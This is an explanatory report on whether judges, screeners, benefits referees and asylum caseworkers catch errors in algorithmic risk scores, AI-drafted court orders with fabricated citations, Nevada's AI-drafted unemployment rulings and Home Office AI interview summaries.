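A high rate of overrides would be reassuring if judges mostly overrode the algorithm when it was wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether they did, using bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city assigned cases to judges at random, so differences in results reflect the judges rather than the defendants they got.

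Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that 90 percent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so only about six did better. They describe most of the 90 percent's overrides as no better than random, meaning that those judges would have done as well by drawing lots to choose which recommendations to reject.

Those few judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm did not have. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers went back to the case reports to identify it. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is easy to notice but a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave. With so few judges, this evidence is suggestive at best.

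The Dane County judge outperformed the tool on unnecessary bail, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool they used. The studies used different tools and different measures of success, and a single judge may not be typical. In both studies, judges often departed from the tool but showed little ability to tell when it was wrong, which signal detection theory calls low sensitivity.

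Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the whole literature that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. An earlier analysis of 22 studies found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find no evidence that judges rely too much on scores, and suggest this should calm fears about automation bias in court.

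That is a fair description of risk scores, but it is less reassuring about checking. A judge who disregards a machine's advice avoids its mistakes but also loses its benefits, which can be large. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which the review also describes, releasing people according to a machine-learning algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Fulfilling a duty to verify is harder than disregarding the advice, because it requires using the machine's work while finding the errors in it.

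### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

The strongest evidence that people can do this on the job comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether a report of suspected child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Software gives them a score for the child's risk. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and showed staff the wrong scores for some families.

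In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this accident to compare the scores that the screeners saw with the ones the software should have produced. The screeners changed their behavior when the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

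The screeners did what a duty to verify requires, without being warned which scores to distrust. They had several advantages over a judge on a bail call. They dealt with the allegation directly and could look up the family's history in county records, which held much of the information the score was supposed to summarize. A low score for a family with a long history of serious reports would have looked odd. A Kentucky judge heard about the defendant from the officer who had calculated the score. If the officer had missed a previous conviction, it would have been missing from both the spoken account and the score, and the judge would have had no way to notice the mistake during the call.

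The screeners also answered the same narrow question repeatedly, so they could learn what score was typical for a given kind of family. A judge with a mixed caseload might see AI drafts on an eviction, a debt and a custody dispute in a row, and would have less chance to learn what a faulty draft looks like.

The study relied on an accidental software fault, not an experiment, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. A "wrong" score here is one that differed from the score correct inputs would have produced, and even that score is only a forecast. Reviewers were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they may still have followed many of them. The study shows that reviewers with their own source of information can distinguish good output from bad to some degree, but it does not establish a rate of catching errors that a court could rely on.

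### Wisconsin's written warnings

Most courts cannot easily give judges the advantages the screeners had, but they can attach a warning to risk scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court required one in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Loomis argued that this was unfair because the company treated its method as a trade secret, so nobody could challenge how the tool had weighed the facts.

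The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep using the scores, provided that a score did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings to the judge that the method is secret, that the tool compares defendants with a national sample that nobody had validated for Wisconsin, that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as too risky, and that such tools need constant monitoring and updating.

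*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The warnings changed people's risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions, and people got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the machine was.

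The participants were not judges, and they made decisions about bail, whereas *Loomis* concerned sentencing. Even so, the result makes sense, because the warnings give general reasons to doubt every score but no way to tell which ones are wrong. Unlike the participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments, who could check the picture, someone who doubted a COMPAS score had nothing to check it against.

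### From scores to drafts

No record available at the hearing can show whether a risk score is right, because the score is a forecast. A judge who doubts a citation can look up whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. The poor results for overrides may therefore understate how well judges would do at existence and support checks.

The score studies are probably also too optimistic because ignoring a score takes no extra effort. A bail judge has to decide anyway, and can do so in the same few minutes with or without the score. A judge who rejects a three-page draft has to correct it or write a new one while the next case waits. In the invented eviction case, the judge has less than two minutes, and signing is the only option that fits the schedule. Frequent overrides of risk scores therefore do not show that judges would often reject drafts.

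A draft also does more of the judge's work than a score does. The Dane County judge formed a view of each defendant at the hearing, whether or not a score came with the case, and that independent view protected defendants from the tool's harshness. A judge who receives a finished ruling, with facts, authorities and an outcome, may never form a separate view to compare it with.

Errors are also harder to locate in a draft than in a risk score. A bail judge needs to ask only whether one number seems too high or too low for the person. A draft can reach the right outcome but get a date wrong, or contain one false sentence among forty accurate ones. A general sense that something was wrong may have been enough for the Allegheny screeners, but a judge reviewing a draft would still not know which sentence to check.

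None of the main studies measured what happens when the same judge has more cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that in other fields, workload affects how people respond to automated advice, but the courtroom evidence doesn't show whether busier judges follow scores more or less. Bail decisions take minutes almost everywhere, so researchers have few slower ones to compare them with.

Researchers have studied risk scores heavily, partly because it is easy to count outcomes such as whether a released defendant returns to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure, and their review leaves out tools that generate documents. Invented citations are easier to count because anyone can look them up after the ruling comes out. But an omission, such as leaving out the tenant's hospital letter, will go uncounted unless someone reopens the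 file.

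## How did AI errors get into signed court orders?

Two federal judges withdrew faulty orders in July 2025. Answering Senator Grassley's questions that October, they said that their chambers had procedures that should have caught the errors, but that nobody applied them before the orders went out.

### An intern's research in New Jersey

Shareholders sued the drug company CorMedix, accusing it of lying about one of its products. The company asked Judge Julien Neals to dismiss the suit, and on June 30 the court issued an opinion refusing to do so. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for some of the research behind the opinion. Neals (2025) wrote that the intern did this without permission and without telling anyone, against the rules of both the chambers and the law school.

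The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* details the list of errors that Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, sent the judge on July 22. The opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases. For example, it said the court in *Dang v. Amarin Corp.* had presumed that executives knew about problems with their main product, when that court had rejected the argument and dismissed the suit. The opinion also attributed five quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making.

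All three misdescribed cases were apparently real, although the opinion gave the wrong court and year for one. A reviewer had to open the decisions to find most of these errors.

Every draft in Neals's chambers was supposed to go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results the law clerks verified. But the court issued an early draft by mistake, before any of that review. Neals had already prohibited staff from using generative AI for research and drafting, but only orally.

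Neals withdrew the opinion the day after Lichtman's letter, 23 days after the court issued it. By then, shareholders suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited it in the same federal district, according to Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations* (2025). Their lawyers agreed to withdraw the citation after opposing counsel pointed out the errors.

Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August that again refused to dismiss the suit. The errors did not change who won, although a judge reconsidering their own ruling does not independently test whether it was right. Neals has since put the ban on generative AI in writing and says the chambers has strengthened its review process.

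### A clerk's draft in Mississippi

On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and universities. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information in the court's records.

The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the order also referred to nonexistent sworn statements by four people. Some of the cases it mentioned did not appear to exist, according to News From The States' *Attorneys baffled by federal judge’s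 order that lists incorrect parties, wrong quotes*.

The Magnolia Tribune reported that lawyers on both sides noticed errors. Two days after the order, the state attorney general's office consulted the plaintiffs and asked Wingate to correct it. The plaintiffs did not object, and Wingate replaced the order the next day.

Wingate's chambers also had several levels of review and citation-checking software, but this draft skipped the review process too. Wingate has since added the second clerk's review that Langham questioned, and now has staff print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft.

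Printing the cases means somebody has confirmed that they exist, and it makes it easier to check whether they support the draft. But it would not have exposed the four nonexistent sworn statements, which would have been in the case file if they were real. The second clerk could discover that they were missing by comparing the draft with the file, but Wingate does not mention this step.

The judges gave almost the same explanation, each writing that the order was an early draft that the court should never have issued. Neither explained how the draft went out under the judge's name or said whether the judge had read it first. These are the judges' own accounts, and releasing a draft by accident is less embarrassing than reading it and missing the errors.

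If the accounts are accurate, nobody carefully reviewed the orders, so these cases are little evidence of how many errors a careful reviewer would catch. The more basic problem was that a court could issue an order before anyone had checked it. Heavy caseloads may not have been the cause. Wingate mentioned "a very busy docket", but neither judge blamed workload, and both had law clerks and checking software.

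### When a lawyer drafts the order

AI errors can also get into an order even when nobody in the judge's chambers uses AI. Trial judges often ask a lawyer for one side to write up the ruling, then sign the result.

That appears to have happened in a Georgia divorce case much like the invented eviction case. Nimat Shahid's husband obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying her only through a published notice. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her. The court held a hearing and refused, and its order relied on two cases that do not exist.

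In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the husband's lawyer seems to have drafted the order, which cited two fictitious cases, according to Judge Watkins's appeal court opinion (2025). The lawyer had already cited both cases in an earlier filing. Watkins suspected generative AI but made no finding about "who (or what)" had put them into the order. On appeal, the lawyer filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant.

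Shahid pointed out the two fictitious cases when she asked for permission to appeal, which the Court of Appeals of Georgia granted on July 18, 2024 (*Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, 2024). The court set the order aside on June 30, 2025, more than 11 months after Shahid identified the problem, and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

In a second Georgia case, Hannah Payne, who was serving life in prison for murder, asked for a new trial. In September 2025, a judge denied her request in an order that a prosecutor had largely written. Six months later, Georgia's Supreme Court justices questioned the prosecutor about nonexistent cases in the order, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DA’s office given 10 days to explain made-up case law* (2026) reports.

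In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, the prosecutor admitted using AI to draft the trial court's order without verifying the citations. In its May 2026 decision, the Supreme Court of Georgia identified at least 11 citations in the order that were fictitious or did not support the point they were cited for. The justices told the trial court to issue a new order and barred lawyers for either side from preparing it.

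In a California dispute over a dog named Kyra, neither side's lawyers nor the court noticed that a cited case was invented. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Her side cited *Marriage of Twigg*, a supposed California Supreme Court decision that Munoz later said came from an article on Reddit. His lawyer's reply did not point out that the case was fictitious.

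A court commissioner acting as a judge ruled against Torres after a hearing in September 2024, then asked Torres's own lawyer to draft the formal order. The draft cited *Twigg* and a second nonexistent case, and the commissioner signed it.

Munoz's lawyer later cited both cases on appeal. When asked to explain, she wrote that they were in the court's official record, so she had assumed that someone had already checked them. She later conceded that AI may have supplied some of the false information. A signature is supposed to identify the person responsible for an order, but here it also gave the lawyer a reason not to check the cases herself.

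In *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), the California Court of Appeal held that the commissioner was wrong to rely on fictitious cases. It still left the order in place, which gave Torres no right to see the dog, because Torres's own lawyer had drafted the order and had not objected to the citations. Torres therefore had no legal remedy for the commissioner's failure to check them.

### Errors from a tribunal's own research

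Two Indian cases involve adjudicators who apparently found the false authorities themselves. In August 2025 a trial judge in Andhra Pradesh relied on four nonexistent judgments in a property dispute. She told the High Court that an AI tool had supplied them, that she had included them in good faith, and that she would verify citations in future (Kanoi, 2026, *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Amount to Misconduct, Not Mere Error*). The High Court accepted her explanation. The Supreme Court of India was harsher in February 2026, declaring that a decision based on fake judgments was misconduct, not an ordinary error.

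The other case began in August 2024, when a company law tribunal in Mumbai opened insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. The tribunal cited six judgments in support. The Supreme Court of India checked all six in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) and found no judgment matching three of the citations. The other three judgments were real, though one was cited under the wrong name, and none contained the paragraph that the tribunal had quoted. The bank said its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

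An appeal tribunal upheld the decision in September 2025 and repeated all six citations in its judgment. The appeal was about whether the guarantee had survived a corporate reorganization, and apparently nobody had questioned the citations. The appellant's lawyer did not point out that they were false until the case reached the Supreme Court. An appeal therefore gives limited protection against false citations if the judges concentrate on the points the parties dispute.

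### Who found the errors

The seven cases differ in how the errors arose, but in none of them did the signing adjudicator bring the errors to light.

| Order | Who raised the errors | What happened to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Neals, New Jersey | Defendant's lawyer | Withdrawn after 23 days |
| Wingate, Mississippi | State's lawyers, after consulting the plaintiffs | Replaced after 3 days |
| Shahid, Georgia | The wife, on appeal | Set aside after more than 11 months |
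| Payne, Georgia | Supreme Court justices | Set aside after nearly 8 months |
| Torres Campos, California | The losing party, on appeal | Upheld |
| Andhra Pradesh property case | Defendants, in the High Court | High Court accepted the judge's explanation; Supreme Court took up the case |
| Mumbai insolvency case | Appellant's lawyer, in the Supreme Court | Set aside after 22 months |

This pattern does not show that judges are bad at catching AI errors, because the public never hears about the errors they catch before signing. The same seven cases could have come to light whether judges caught 10% of errors or 99%.

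The cases also don't show how many errors remain undiscovered. All seven orders contained invented or misdescribed material that someone could disprove by looking it up. None came to light because of an omission like that of the tenant's hospital letter, but omissions may be just as common in signed orders.

Even when someone finds an error, its cause may stay hidden. The ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain further. The clerk's use of Perplexity became public only after Grassley asked about it. Both federal judges also removed the faulty orders from public view so that nobody would rely on them, which protects other litigants but makes the errors harder to study.

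There is no official count of AI errors in judges' own orders. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts gave Grassley no figure for them, and it does not systematically track how judges respond to AI in filings.

### What if a party has no lawyer?

Lawyers caught the two federal errors quickly because they read the orders closely and knew the cases well. In the crowded state courts described at the Stanford conference, three-quarters of litigants had no lawyer. If the tenant in the hypothetical eviction case is one of them, the landlord's lawyer may be the only person in the case able to recognize a fictitious citation, but has little reason to challenge a ruling in the landlord's favor.

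The tenant could search online for the four cited cases, but would first have to suspect that a judge's order might cite a case that does not exist. Checking whether a real case supports the ruling would be harder, because the tenant would have to understand what the earlier court decided.

Litigants without lawyers struggle to verify their own filings. In New York, judges dealt with fake citations and other false information in at least 13 cases over about a year, and six involved people representing themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). One of these litigants said they had no access to specialized legal resources, and someone in that position is unlikely to be able to check a judge's citations either.

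A tenant who missed the error at first might still be able to raise it on appeal. The California judges called Torres's situation highly unusual because his own lawyer had written the faulty order. But the tenant would have to find the mistake and file an appeal, possibly after losing the apartment. Known cases therefore probably underrepresent courts where few people have lawyers, including some of the courts with the least time to check.

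### How often do judges use AI?

Whether seven faulty orders is a lot depends on how many orders AI has helped to produce. Nobody has that total, but we have some evidence about how many federal judges use AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in December 2025, and 112 responded.

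More than 60% of the judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about tasks, only two (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 6.4%, or about 4 to 110 federal judges, and that range assumes the respondents were typical.

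The judges who responded may not have been typical. More than three-quarters of the sample did not respond, and the survey came less than two months after Neals and Wingate explained their errors to the Senate. Judges who use AI may have been reluctant to admit it, or especially interested in taking part. The survey also left out state and immigration courts, so it does not measure AI use there.

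Judges' limited knowledge of their staff's AI use may be a bigger problem. In both federal cases, someone else in chambers had used the AI tool. In the survey, 45% of judges reported that nobody else in their chambers used AI for work, but a few wrote that they did not know. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underestimate their staff's use than to overestimate it. Before the CorMedix errors were discovered, Neals might reasonably have reported that nobody in chambers used generative AI for research.

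Comparing an AI draft with a person's own research can expose its errors. One judge described a law clerk who finished a legal memo and then asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI memo were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, so the result is weak evidence about current products. Because the clerk had already done the research, nobody needed to rely on the AI memo.

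Training and rules on AI were patchy. When asked whether court administrators had provided AI training, 45.5% of judges said no and 15.7% were unsure. About three-quarters of the judges offered training attended. One-third of judges allowed their staff to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy.

### A ban or written rules?

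Neals responded by keeping the ban on generative AI and putting it in writing. Staff can no longer claim they misheard or forgot the rule, but it still works only if they follow it. The intern had broken the existing ban and told nobody, so the chambers had no reason to treat the research as AI output.

A complete ban is also hard to define. Neals distinguishes generative AI used for drafting from ordinary research tools whose AI features can't be avoided. Even the chambers' citation-checking software uses AI.

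Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard takes the opposite approach. She uses AI for work ranging from routine tasks to first drafts of orders and has written guidelines for its use in chambers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Her warning that law students who learned to write with generative AI may arrive in chambers "thinking that's fine" fits the New Jersey case well.

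If staff can use AI openly, they have less reason to hide it, so a reviewer is more likely to know which drafts to check for invented quotations. But allowing AI also gives reviewers more AI drafts to check. Goddard wrote the guidelines with privacy in mind, and protecting private information does not make drafts more accurate. No study here compares error rates in chambers that ban AI and chambers that allow it.

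Neither approach stops errors in orders that outside lawyers draft. A judge who prohibits AI in chambers can still sign a proposed order that contains AI errors, and writing every order in chambers takes time that busy courts may not have. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose court in Laredo, Texas, has one of the country's busiest dockets, wrote that the court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

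## What have AI drafts and summaries done in benefits appeals and asylum claims?

In most of those court cases, someone used AI on their own initiative. Two government agencies have instead made it part of routine casework, in processes designed to include a human check. Nevada chose a Google model to draft rulings on unemployment appeals. The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, uses an OpenAI model to summarize asylum interviews.

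### Nevada's draft rulings

People in Nevada who disagree with a decision on their unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and issues a written ruling within 30 days. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* describes a new process in which an AI model drafts the ruling. The model receives a transcript of the Zoom hearing and compares the record with state and federal law and earlier cases. The referee checks the draft's findings and the law it cites before signing.

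A referee who disagrees with an AI draft must revise it, and the state's employment department then investigates the discrepancy, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The department could learn from these investigations which mistakes the model tends to make. They also make disagreeing with a draft more work than signing it.

Nevada's contract with Google, which state officials approved in August 2024, requires a 90% success rate, measured by how often state workers judge the decision correct, according to The Nevada Independent's March 2026 article *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The state wants the actual rate to be slightly higher. The article does not explain how the state would score a draft that reaches the right result but cites the wrong statute.

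When the department tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes did not use all the documents in the file. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said staff had fixed both faults, but that teaching the AI to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected. The second fault is more worrying because omissions are harder for a reviewer to find.

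It is unclear whether the tool is in use. In May 2025 Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, described it to Route Fifty as already working. Ten months later, The Nevada Independent reported that the department would start using it "in the coming weeks". *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column in The Nevada Independent by the consultant Bryan Driscoll, treats the rollout as complete but gives no launch date. The tool is probably live, but none of these accounts includes an error count from real appeals.

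The tool was meant to clear a backlog of appeals, but staff cleared most of the backlog without it. Sewell told Gizmodo in September 2024, when the launch was still months away, that the number of waiting appeals had fallen from more than 40,000 to fewer than 5,000.

### When the time saving disappears

Nevada's officials have given two very different estimates of how long checking takes.

| Date of estimate | AI writes the draft | Referee checks it | Same work without AI |
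|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes | 15 minutes to a day |
| March 2026 | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes | 10 minutes to several hours |

The shortest check in the later estimate takes twice as long as the longest in the earlier one. The officials did not explain the change, but they may have decided that referees needed more time because of the faults in testing.

Under the later estimate, the time saved depends on how hard the case is. The next table leaves out the five minutes of drafting, when the referee can do other work.

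| Time to decide without AI | Saved with a 10-minute check | Saved with a 30-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | 20 minutes lost |
| 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0 |
| 3 hours | 2 h 50 min | 2 h 30 min |

Simple cases presumably need the shorter checks, so AI drafts save roughly no time on the quickest appeals, and nearly all of the time saved comes from the long ones. Rejected drafts reduce the savings a little. If a referee spends 30 minutes on each check and rewrites one draft in ten from scratch, the average saving on three-hour cases is 2 hours 12 minutes, compared with 2 hours 30 minutes if no drafts are rejected.

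The large savings also depend on what the referee does in those 30 minutes. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a five-hour hearing produces a transcript of about 45,000 words, which takes three hours to read at 250 words a minute. A referee who checks the draft in half an hour is therefore relying mostly on memory and notes.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent people in these appeals, told Gizmodo that the state will get its time savings only "if the review is very cursory". The department's estimates support this claim for simple cases. It is too strong for long cases, because a referee who ran the hearing a week earlier may be able to check a draft properly without rereading the transcript, but it becomes more convincing the longer the referee waits to read the draft.

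### A thousand appeals

Suppose the tool performs exactly as the contract requires and drafts 1,000 rulings, 100 of them wrong. The number of wrong rulings that reach the public then depends on how many the referees catch.

| Catch rate | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong rulings issued | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 5% |
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 2% |
| 95% | 95 | 5 | 0.5% |

Nobody has published what share of AI errors Nevada's referees catch. If they caught about a third, as the physicians in Biro's study did with faulty messages, they would issue about 67 wrong rulings. They may catch considerably more, since they heard the evidence themselves.

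Reviewers need more time to catch more errors. Checking 1,000 drafts takes 50 to 83 hours at the earlier estimate of three to five minutes each, and 167 to 500 hours at the later estimate. In Lijo's search model, a 95% catch rate takes more than four times as long to reach as a 50% rate.

The department can also reduce wrong rulings by improving the drafts. If the tool were right 95% of the time and referees still caught only half of its mistakes, 25 wrong rulings would go out. With the original tool, referees would have to catch 75% of the mistakes to get the same result.

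Referees also got some rulings wrong before AI. Amy Perez, who oversaw the modernization of unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that governments should use these tools only if they are at least as good as a human. To apply that test, Nevada would need to know how often referees make mistakes without the tool. If they get 2% of rulings wrong, for example, the new process is as accurate only if referees catch at least 80% of the tool's errors and never introduce errors into correct drafts.

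Errors of fact matter most because a court may be unable to correct them. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. A claimant could therefore lose in court because a referee signed a draft containing an invented fact.

### What the referee knows

Referees have a major advantage over most of the reviewers in the earlier experiments. As Stanfield put it, they took part in the hearing, "so they know what they're looking for". Someone who heard a worker describe a supervisor's threats will probably notice if the draft leaves them out. Referees also work in one area of law and often see similar disputes. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, who resisted many wrong risk scores, had similar advantages.

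Having attended the hearing helps a referee less when checking the law in a draft. Stanfield also called the system "somewhat of a training tool", because it can find a legal provision that a referee has never seen. The referee can confirm that the provision exists and read it, but may not know that a different one governs the case. New referees who learn the law from the tool's drafts will find it especially hard to notice errors in them.

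Workplace pressure could weaken the check further. Driscoll predicts that a referee who often rejects drafts will seem to be slowing down a process the department built for speed. The smaller backlog should ease this pressure, but Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits within a few years of a new rule, and a referee's habits could change too.

### The Home Office's interview summaries

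UK asylum caseworkers have a harder job checking AI output. They decide whether a person has a well-founded fear of persecution, and much of the evidence comes from an interview whose transcript can exceed 50 pages. The caseworker who decides the claim may not have conducted the interview. One Home Office tool produces a short summary of the transcript. Another searches official reports to answer caseworkers' questions about conditions in the countries people have fled.

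The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots of both tools. The summary tool had two eight-week trials in 2024, in two offices that were available to take part. In the first, 60 caseworkers used summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 used summaries and 15 did not. Participants recorded their own times for a total of 429 cases.

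Caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing transcripts, a saving of 32%. This implies that the review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. In a separate trial, the search tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case.

Technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. Only 26 caseworkers who used the remaining summaries answered the first survey, and six of them (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. The evaluators discarded the second survey because it had just six responses.

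The Home Office learned from the pilot how often the tool produced a bad summary and how people worked with good ones. Screening out the bad summaries protected the asylum seekers, but it also meant the Home Office did not learn how many errors caseworkers would have caught.

The finding on quality has the same problem. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions, approved a similar share in both groups, and attributed none of the failures to the tool. This is mildly reassuring about summaries that a specialist has already approved, but it provides little evidence about ordinary use, where nobody screens each summary first.

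The evaluators interviewed 11 caseworkers to check for over-reliance, and none thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. But people are bad at noticing this kind of influence on themselves, as the pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire message showed.

### Finding a fact that is missing

An asylum applicant might tell her interviewer, on page 31 of the transcript, that police once questioned her about her brother's political activities. The AI summary might cover her own protests and her journey to the UK but leave out the questioning. The caseworker could check every sentence of the summary against the transcript, find them all true, and still not learn about the questioning.

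A false statement is easier to catch than an omission because it gives the caseworker something specific to look up. If the summary included a false claim that the police had held the applicant for three days, the caseworker could search the transcript for the arrest. To rule out an omission, someone has to read all 50 pages and decide what matters, which is the work the summary was supposed to reduce.

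False statements were also slow to check because the summaries in the pilot did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. The Home Office said the designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and that it might reconsider.

The woman is best placed to notice that the summary omits her brother, but the Home Office does not show claimants the summaries or tell them that it uses AI. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) points out that claimants may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary.

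### Is it lawful?

The Home Office argues in its defense that the summary only helps caseworkers find their way around a case. *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to a question in Parliament (Norris, 2026), states that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. In an earlier answer, Norris said that the government's Cabinet Office Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the pilot study's methods.

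The department also has good reason to want faster decisions, since 80,841 people were waiting for a first decision on their claims at the end of September 2025. Long transcripts are tiring to read, and a caseworker who starts with a clear outline may understand them better.

Three barristers set out the case against the asylum AI tools in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organization. The Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service, names the barristers as Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They accept that no issue arises if a caseworker uses an AI summary as an aid but still properly considers all of the source material.

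The barristers object to caseworkers relying on the summary alone. The law requires the person who decides a claim to take every relevant fact into account, and the barristers argue that it is not enough for software to have processed the fact. If the caseworker relies on a summary that omits the police questioning, the decision may be legally irrational, even if it looks sensible. Where someone could face torture after removal from the UK, human rights law also requires a rigorous assessment of that danger.

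The barristers say the department also has two duties of its own. It must make adequate inquiries into the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions, before and after introducing the tools. It must also be fair to claimants, which in their view means telling claimants about the AI and giving them its output. These duties matter because they do not depend on how carefully any one caseworker reads.

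The opinion's best practical argument is that it is hard to see how the tool saves time if caseworkers read the whole transcript carefully to confirm each summary. If it does save time, the barristers suspect that caseworkers are not reading everything. Illingworth similarly argues that caseworkers save the 23 minutes only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript.

The dilemma is somewhat oversimplified. Caseworkers in the pilot still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, so they did not abandon it, and people read faster when they already know the outline of a story. But the evaluation did not measure how much of each transcript they read, so they may have read all of it more quickly or skipped a third of it. The barristers would probably accept a faster reading of the whole transcript, but not a partial one.

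The opinion is also weaker on the search tool. Users in the Home Office's pilot reported that this tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, but the barristers assume that, like the summary tool, it gives no references.

The two sides disagree about what caseworkers have to do. Alsherif and Deen (2026) state in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the original material. This seems to contradict Norris, but both statements could be true, because a rule that caseworkers must read the transcript does not necessarily require them to compare it with the summary. A caseworker could read the summary first, skim the transcript with that version of events in mind, and honestly report having read everything.

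The opinion is advice to a campaigning organization, and a court could disagree with it. But its argument about relevant facts seems hard to rebut, because the Home Office's own defense depends on caseworkers reading the full record.

### After the rollout

All asylum caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025, and the summary tool went into operation on April 27, 2026. The specialists no longer approve every summary. Between April and July they checked a sample of 203.

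Of those, 45 (22%) failed. Reviewers rechecked 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, and 30 failed the second review, or 15% of the original sample. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%. If the sample was random, the true first-stage failure rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 28%.

The comparison with the pilot is rough because the criteria differ. Illingworth, quoting the Home Office's replies to information requests, reports that a summary now fails if reviewers consider it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. Some failed summaries may therefore be unhelpful but contain no errors. Reviewers also score whether a summary includes the most important facts, but a low score for this does not make it fail. A summary that left out the police questioning could pass, so the failure rate may understate omissions.

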